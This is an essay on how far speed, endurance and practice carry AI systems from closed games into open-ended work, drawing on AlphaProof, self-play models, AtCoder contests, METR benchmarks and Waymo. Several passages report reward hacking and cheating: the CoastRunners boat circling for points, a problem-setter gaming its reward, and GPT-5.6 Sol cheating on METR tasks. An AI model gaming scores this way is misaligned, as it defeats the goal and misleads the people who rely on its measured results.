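A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but the check doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. It can run new software in seconds, but the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. We understand the physics of a car but not the behaviour of other drivers. Medical researchers often measure something like blood pressure because waiting to see who lives longer would take decades, but a drug can improve the measurement without helping the patient. Similarly, a company can raise this year's profit by neglecting repairs.

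### When thinking is not the slow part

Delay also limits how much a machine gains from speed. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If a project spends a share *w* of its time waiting on the world, and a machine does everything else *s* times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Suppose a team spends four weeks of a ten-week project waiting for laboratory results, deliveries and replies, and the other six thinking and writing. Then *w*, the share of time spent waiting, is 0.4.

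| Thinking speed | Time for the project | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 weeks | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 4.6 weeks | 2.2 |
| 100 times faster | 4.06 weeks | 2.46 |
| Infinitely fast | 4 weeks | 2.5 |

Even an infinitely fast thinker would finish the project only 2.5 times as fast. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in speed, and all further increases together save about four days. When AlphaZero practises chess, *w* is close to zero, so each increase in speed shortens the practice almost in proportion.

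In the formula, the waiting time is fixed, but a better thinker may be able to reduce it. If a machine chose its experiments so well that it needed only half as many, the wait might fall to two weeks, and the project could run up to five times faster than before. As in chess, good judgement about what to try can matter more than speed.

Some waits are hard to shorten, however clever the machine. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, are optimistic about machines that learn from the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), they still expect real-world trials of a new drug to take time even if AI helps to design it, and they think such delays may naturally slow AI systems that improve themselves.

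### What parallel attempts can shorten

Machines can also save time by making many attempts at once, as AlphaZero did on its 5,000 chips. This works best when the attempts don't depend on each other. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 simultaneous attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300) and take no longer than a single attempt.

Parallel attempts help less when each step depends on the result of the last. Suppose an engineer wants to know at which of 1,024 temperature settings a glue starts to fail, and each test takes a week. Testing the middle setting halves the remaining range, so ten tests in a row find the answer in ten weeks. Running 31 tests at a time cuts the range to a thirty-second each week, so the engineer finds the answer in two weeks but needs 62 tests instead of ten. Even with more tests at a time, the engineer can't get the answer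 in less than one week.

Running attempts in parallel also doesn't shorten any single attempt. Doctors who want to know how many patients survive for five years have to wait five years. Following 10,000 patients instead of 100 gives them a more precise answer, but not an earlier one. Many things can't be tested in parallel at all because they exist only once. A firm can show different web pages to different customers, but it can't both merge with a competitor and stay independent to compare the results.

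Somebody also has to find the successful attempt among the failures. If 300 programs each write a long argument and only three are right, a person may have to read hundreds of pages to find a correct one. An automatic checker removes the need for that reading, which is a large part of why mathematics has become so much like a game.

### Formal proof as a game with a checker

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. A program that looks for a proof in Lean is in much the same position as a chess program, because it has a limited set of legal steps at each point and can use the computer check to find out whether its proof is valid.

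Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof learned from proofs checked in Lean. The developers first had a language model translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement, using AlphaZero's learning method. It trained on each proof that Lean verified, which made it better at later problems. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more.

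Mistakes in translation did little damage during training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, and Lean can check a proof or disproof of it just as well. At the 2024 Olympiad, where a mistranslation could have meant failing a whole problem, people translated the problems by hand.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the machines took up to three days on some problems. AlphaProof spent part of that time practising. It generated variations of the contest problems and trained on those it could prove until it found a full solution. A person stuck on a problem also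 tries easier versions of it, but only a few.

The two systems solved neither of the combinatorics problems, so a perfect checker did not guarantee success. But the checker allowed practice on a scale never possible in informal mathematics, where a person has to read each proof and may miss an error.

### Language models that set their own problems

AlphaProof still relied on people for its million or so starting problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without human-supplied problems by having one language model both set and solve programming problems. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one from the other two. It might predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

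Python, the programming language, serves as the referee. It runs each proposed program to find the right answer and rejects programs that crash. It also rejects programs that give different results when run twice, or that use parts of Python that might damage the computer. The model earns a reward for each correct solution, and a separate reward for setting useful problems. If it solves a proposed problem in a share *r* of its attempts, the reward for setting it is

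0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise

A model that sets its own problems gets a reward of 0.75 for a problem it solves in two attempts out of eight. It gets no reward for a problem it always or never solves, because it can't learn much from either kind. As the model improves, hard problems become easy and no longer bring a reward, so it has to set harder ones. Self-play chess also gets harder as the model improves, because its opponent gets stronger too.

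Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single program that returns its input. They then tested the model on programming and mathematics problems written by people. The average score of a model with seven billion adjustable numbers rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-made problems. Most of the gain came in mathematics, which the model had not practised. Larger models gained more. The score rose by 5.7 points for a model with three billion adjustable numbers and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

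"Zero" refers only to this last stage of training. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, so unlike AlphaZero, it did not start from nothing. Its gains were also much smaller than AlphaZero's rise from random play to beating Stockfish.

One reason may be that a language model learns less from each attempt. The Dwarkesh Podcast, introducing an interview with Eric Jang about rebuilding AlphaGo, explains that the program's search suggests a better choice at every move. A language model, by contrast, may write more than 100,000 tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, so a simple training method can't identify which tokens helped.

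*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this kind of self-play depends on the referee. A model wrote Python programs and predicted their output, and before training it was right about 14% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% when the researchers admitted to training only programs that ran and gave the same result twice, but fell below 1% under all four reward schemes when they admitted every program. Without the filter, the model had begun to write programs that had no single right answer to learn, because their output depended on things like random ordering.

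With the filter on, the model improved even when its reward for solving a problem didn't depend on the right answer. The model answered each problem 16 times, and an answer earned a higher reward if it matched more of the others. Without the filter, the same reward trained the model to repeat the same wrong answers.

The filter matters because it turns part of programming back into a closed game. Pu and colleagues also ran the experiment in a tiny language where every program has exactly one result. There, removing the filter did no serious harm as long as the reward depended on the true answer, though the model hardly improved. Most work has no test as simple as running a program twice. People often use another language model as the judge instead, but the judge's competence then limits how much the learner can improve, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the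 field.

Small leaks in the filter are also easy to miss. When the researchers let in 5% of the programs that failed the test, the gap between the model's reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Its scores on separate test problems held up until the leak was much larger, so a developer who watched only those scores would have noticed the problem late. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes systems of this kind as quick to stall or collapse, and proposes that they seek new information from outside. That would help with the shortage of new problems, but it would make the practice less self-contained and probably slower.

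### Learning from the world itself

If nobody can write an exact simulator, a program might learn one, as DeepMind's MuZero (2019) did for games. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out what position each move leads to, while MuZero's uses a neural network that has learned to predict what matters for planning, such as which moves are promising and who is likely to win. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and also played dozens of Atari video games very well. But it learned by playing the real games millions of times, which is practical for Atari but impossible for a corporate merger.

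Predicting the physical world is harder. Caches to Caches' *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) points out that programs of the time could predict only a few frames of video before the results went wrong, while a robot might need to consider every likely future for hundreds of frames. Video models have become far better since then, but small errors still add up over hundreds of frames. The post suggests predicting what kinds of things will happen instead of exactly what the world will look like. This is much easier, provided the program can identify which details are safe to ignore.

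Silver and Sutton want programs to learn directly from the world. They accept that game-playing programs never progressed from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. Language models then learned a huge range of tasks from human writing, but Silver and Sutton argue that the best of this data is running out and that imitation can't produce new discoveries. When people rate a program's suggestions before anyone has tried them, the program also can't learn a strategy that the raters don't appreciate.

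They propose instead an agent that learns over months or years from what happens in the world. Its rewards would come from measurements such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results, or the strength of a new material. A user could ask to get fitter, and a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, then adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user was.

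This is a proposal, not an experiment, and the strongest result it cites is AlphaProof, whose proofs could be checked exactly. Measuring real outcomes would give programs a better measure of success in many kinds of work. It would not let them start over without consequences or get results sooner. A student, for example, would still take the exam only at the end of the course. But millions of agents could pool what they learn from millions of users, which no doctor or teacher can do. I think the proposal is therefore strongest for tasks that many people repeat and that produce results within days, and weak for rare decisions with distant consequences.

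### When more practice makes things worse

Practice against an imperfect simulator or score can do harm, and the harm can grow with the number of attempts. Suppose an engineer uses a simulator to choose among designs that are all equally good, and each design's score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring design of ten will look about 1.5 points better than it is. The top design of 1,000 will look about 3.2 points better, and the top design of a million about 4.9. Picking the highest score favors designs with the largest errors, so a flaw that hardly matters to someone testing ten designs can decide the result for a machine testing a million.

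Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a program earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In 2016, OpenAI described a case involving a program it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives players points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI used these points as the reward and assumed that a program trained to maximize them would also learn to finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but the program scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

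CoastRunners had known rules, an exact simulator, free restarts and quick results. It lacked only a score that was itself the goal, so unlimited practice made the program playing it very good at scoring points instead of achieving the goal.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case in formal mathematics, where Lean rejects false proofs. One model tried to solve 3,323 problems, while a second set practice problems for it. When the second model was rewarded only for setting problems that were hard but solvable, it learned over a long run to make them needlessly complicated. By the end, more than 80% required a proof that at least one statement in a list was true, and the list was often long and convoluted. These problems earned a good reward but did little to help the solver with the original ones.

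To fix this, the researchers added a third model that scored each practice problem for clarity and for relevance to a problem the solver had not yet solved. They estimate that the solver would eventually solve 7% more problems this way than with ordinary reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, the small solver had solved more of the problems than a model almost 100 times its size could solve in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model, because by then it had made 6.3 million attempts at these and related problems.

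The remedy also depended on people. To write the third model's instructions, Bailey and colleagues read practice problems during a long test run and noted their flaws. Lean could check every proof, but people had to judge which problems were worth proving.

Silver and Sutton similarly expect to correct bad rewards by changing them when people show concern, much as managers change a target when they notice staff gaming it. They admit that this may not always work. Correction also takes longer outside games. Anyone watching the boat could see within a minute that something was wrong. If a program running a factory raises profits by skipping maintenance, the first breakdown may come years later, after thousands of decisions have taught the program to keep skipping it.

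## Evidence from programming, research and driving

Programming contests fall between closed games and open-ended work. The organizers specify each problem completely and a computer scores the answers, but contestants may write any program they like. The Japanese company AtCoder holds one of the hardest contests, the World Tour Finals, in Tokyo every year, with 12 finalists in each of two divisions. In the algorithm division, programs must find exact answers, and a contestant gets all the points for a problem or none. In the heuristic division, everyone works on a single problem that nobody can solve perfectly in the time available, and the best approximation wins.

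### The AtCoder finals of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI entered a model in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, a programming contest. Contestants had ten hours and had to wait at least five minutes between submissions. This limited each contestant to about 120 submissions, so the model couldn't win by submitting thousands of guesses, although it could try out ideas before submitting. The final ranking depended only on each contestant's last valid program, which AtCoder ran on new inputs.

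The model led for most of the contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as about 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. Dębiak described himself as "completely exhausted" and "barely alive" by the end. Endurance does not seem to have decided the contest, since the model lost its lead as he tired.

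Between the two finals, an agent from Sakana AI finished ahead of all 804 human participants in a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest. Sakana AI says the agent found a new algorithm that did better than the one the problem setters had in mind. An open contest like this is easier to win than a final.

In July 2026 OpenAI's system won both divisions. The heuristic problem, which 안 describes in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, was about stage lighting. Contestants had to place mirrors, beam splitters and light-absorbing blocks on a 20×20 grid to produce 100 required brightness levels, with at most 200 changes to the parts. That was too few to rebuild the layout for each level, so a good solution needed one structure that could produce many levels with small changes.

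According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the competition's organizers had chosen a problem designed to help people succeed. A human briefly led on the second day, but OpenAI's model finished close to the maximum score, with about seven times as many points as the best person. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match it.

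In the algorithm division, the system scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. The point values come from AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, and most of the timings from The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026):

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | solved within about an hour | one solved it sooner |
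| B | 900 | solved within about an hour | solved |
| C | 1,500 | solved within about an hour | nobody solved it |
| D | 2,500 | solved after about three hours | solved |
| E | 2,500 | solved after almost six hours and five wrong attempts | nobody solved it |

The runner-up must have solved A, B and D, because no other combination without C and E adds up to 4,300.

Speed helped the system. After two hours it had solved three problems, while no human had solved more than one. Stamina may have helped as well, since the contest lasted seven hours and the system solved problem E in the sixth hour. In the two-day heuristic contest, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* barred submissions between ten at night and eight in the morning, but a program could still work during those hours while its opponents slept.

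Neither advantage explains the change since 2025, because the earlier model also worked for ten hours without a break and lost. That year, OpenAI's models weren't good enough to enter the algorithm division. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the 2026 contest that six months earlier its systems could not have solved most of these problems. The new system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program for using more computation during the contest. Better models, more computation or both made the difference, but we can't tell from the contest how much each contributed, because the rules gave everyone the same time but not the same computing power.

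*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) separates the effects of practice and computation more clearly. On the 2025 problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, a small model scored 130 points out of 600. After further training on problems chosen from a set of 22,000, it scored 291. When it could also write many different solutions, evaluate them and improve them during the test, it scored 468, enough for a gold medal. Practice therefore added 161 points and extra computation added 177, though the computation might have added fewer points without the practice.

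A larger system then attempted the 2026 problems during the olympiad itself, so it could not have seen them in training. It had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. It scored 535.4, and the best student scored 498.27.

AtCoder has since restricted generative AI in its short heuristic contests, starting on 29 August 2026. *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* still allows certain code-completion tools, on the grounds that they don't replace the thinking and experimenting the contests are about. For long contests, the company plans separate divisions for people working alone and people working with AI.

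### Measuring tasks by how long people need

A contest lasts a day or two, but many software projects take months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure models' progress on longer tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long human experts take to complete it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time.

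METR measured the human times by paying people to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success. According to the blog emptysqua.re, people had up to eight hours per task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so two people who needed two hours and eight hours would give a task length of four hours. The models had no time limit and could fail only by giving a wrong answer. A twelve-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the task takes people, and the model may finish it in one hour.

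METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the time a task takes people and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

This is a form of the Elo formula, with task length in place of the opponent's rating. The number *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success, but only 63 minutes for 80%. Those values imply that *b* is about 0.53, which makes the curve very flat. Extending it to 95% gives a horizon of about three minutes. This is only an extrapolation, but people who depend on software usually need it to work more than half the time. A project that requires ten tasks in a row to succeed has about an 11% chance of success if each task has an 80% chance, and about one chance in a thousand if each has a 50% chance.

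The gap between the two horizons also bears on endurance. If a model had the same risk of making a mistake that ruins the task in every hour's worth of human work, a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 4 hours 40 minutes. The estimate is far shorter, at 63 minutes, so a constant risk of mistakes can't explain the results. The model must find some short tasks hard and some long ones easy. The time horizon mostly measures what a model can do, and is a poor measure of how well it keeps going.

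### A work week, give or take

The first five values in this table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from a report in The Information, summarized in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). That value is based on a newer set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
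|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about one work week |

The horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, according to the same report. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

The individual values are much less certain than the trend. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, because measuring a horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. David Rein, who works at METR, said the measurement is "extremely noisy". METR (2026) explained in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models failed fewer of the tasks. Correcting one modelling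 mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12. By May, METR considered any value above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

Cheating also makes measurement harder. METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust. This choice matters a lot when the curve is flat. If a model passes 60% of tasks of a given length but cheated in one of every six passes, counting those runs as failures lowers the pass rate to 50%. If the curve is as flat as Opus 4.6's and the odds of passing fall by the same factor at every length, the horizon drops by more than half.

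*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, gives results from a larger set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### How realistic the tasks are

Most of METR's original tasks have the features that make practice easy in games. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the METR researchers' own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for judgement about what counts as a good answer. No task involves other agents to cooperate or compete with, and few involve a limited resource that must be used carefully or a heavy penalty for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

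That goes too far, because software engineers do get tasks with clear tests, and a model that can do a week of such work is useful even if it can't choose the next project. But Witkin is right that the human times don't automatically apply elsewhere. A bug that takes a newcomer a day to fix might take the program's maintainer an hour, so a model with a one-day horizon may save the maintainer very little time.

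Companies have begun to compare the benchmark with their own work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures released by OpenAI and Google, that models manage much shorter tasks inside those companies than the benchmark implies. He writes that the length of internal OpenAI tasks that models could complete at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. But staff decide which jobs to give the models, and if they give better models vaguer and harder jobs, success rates can stay flat while the models improve. Even so, jobs that people wanted done are closer to open-ended work than any set of test tasks.

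### What extra hours are worth

When METR calculates time horizons, it ignores how long the model takes. An earlier METR study, *RE-Bench* (2024), gave people and agents the same amount of time, so it comes closer to testing speed. The benchmark has seven problems in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster or improving a small model with limited computing power. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

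| Total time | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | experts narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which explains the first row. A person may need much of the first two hours to understand the code. But the agents soon ran out of useful ideas, while the experts kept finding improvements.

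In the last row, the human result is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, and the agents' result is likewise the best of many attempts. Neither side worked for 32 hours without stopping, so *RE-Bench* shows how much speed helps over a working day but doesn't test human endurance.

The agents of 2024 are long out of date, but a similar pattern appeared in July 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement for the same money. With a smaller budget the agent achieves more, and with a larger one the person does. METR tested this measure on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps.

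METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each further 1% of speed. Six models then started from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

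METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain. If it reflects improvements from earlier in the competition, when they were easier to find, the comparison is unfair to the agents. The competition's maintainer thought that roughly 70% of the agents' ideas were usable, although many weren't very original. The two contributors said that people also spend most of their time on ideas that don't work. An agent that can try bad ideas cheaply should do well at this kind of work, and the better models had started to do so.

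### Research that its judges rejected

In the training competition, anyone can check whether an idea worked by timing it. Most research has no such test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers reviewed both results and rejected them. A second run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way.

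The study covers only two cases, and the judges were not neutral, since each had already answered the question and may have preferred their own answer. They also knew better than anyone else where a plausible result could be wrong. The study doesn't isolate the effects of speed, endurance or practice. The agents had all three advantages and still did not produce research that the authors would accept.

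METR's November tests support the same conclusion. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning has brought the largest gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models get much less practice at choosing research directions, because a computer can't tell which ones are promising.

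### More code and slightly more software

Programmers have used AI on a large scale for long enough to show whether faster work leads to more finished work. Developers usually propose changes to a program as *pull requests*, which colleagues review before accepting. He and colleagues (July 2026) found pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline. That is a large increase, but it counts proposals rather than finished work. If a team's reviewers could just keep up with ten a day, they would now receive about 21, and about 11 a day would pile up unless reviewing got faster too.

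Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases, the finished versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. With a 180% increase in coding, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release as before.

Numbers like these would follow from Amdahl's law if AI hadn't sped up about 64% of the work behind a release, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. This estimate is rough because "as much as 180%" is the largest effect, not the average. The extra coding may also have gone into smaller changes, or into making each release better rather than releasing more often. Better releases should eventually attract more users, but the download figures don't show that yet, perhaps because users have limited time to try new software.

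These studies are the most direct evidence on whether the advantage of speed carries over from games to ordinary work. They suggest that it partly does, since 30% more releases is a substantial gain for a whole industry. They don't completely isolate the effect of speed, because an AI assistant also knows things a programmer would otherwise have to look up.

AI companies may be getting more out of AI. Newsroom America also mentions a claim from a heavily redacted METR study in November that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If half the work stayed as slow as before, the other half would have to become instant to produce that doubling.

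### Driving without getting tired

Endurance should matter more in driving than in any of these other activities. Driving is easy for most people most of the time, and many serious crashes happen because someone was tired, drunk or looking at a phone. The best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers over 56.7 million miles, up to the end of January 2025. That distance is about 95 lifetimes of driving for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years. The researchers matched the human figures by place, road type and vehicle type.

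Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, airbag deployments or suspected serious injuries than human drivers. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with injuries fell by 96% (margin of error 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash in the study was significantly more common with Waymo. Serious injuries fell by about 85%, but that figure is based on only a handful of crashes.

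The comparison covers too few miles to measure a difference in deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, so average human driving would lead to fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. Most of the study's authors worked for Waymo, although the crash reports came from a public federal database. The results apply only to streets in a few cities with mild weather.

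Human drivers in the comparison had older cars on average, which might have made Waymo look better than it is. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re allowed for this in a study of insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer liability claims for injuries than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety equipment, so newer cars would close very little of the gap.

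It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to endurance. Waymo's cars don't get tired, but they also see in every direction at once, keep to the speed limit and react quickly, and their software has practised on billions of simulated miles. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could easily beat it without being better than an alert, sober person.

In 2022 Waymo's researchers tried to separate these causes with a computer model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, they substituted the model for a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. In these crashes, constant attention alone would have achieved most of the software's benefit. However, there were few reconstructions, and Waymo built both the software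 and the model of the human.

Constant attention doesn't help when the software interprets sensor data incorrectly. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, which is illegal because children may be crossing. A tired driver's mistake involves one car, but Waymo's whole fleet runs the same software, so the same error can recur at every bus stop until engineers correct it.

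Comparing Waymo with human drivers by time of day would test endurance more directly. If Waymo's advantage comes mainly from never being tired or drunk, it should be largest in the early hours and much smaller mid-morning on a weekday, when most drivers are alert and sober. Researchers would have to allow for differences in traffic and lighting, and they would need many more miles of driving, because few people take taxis in the early hours.
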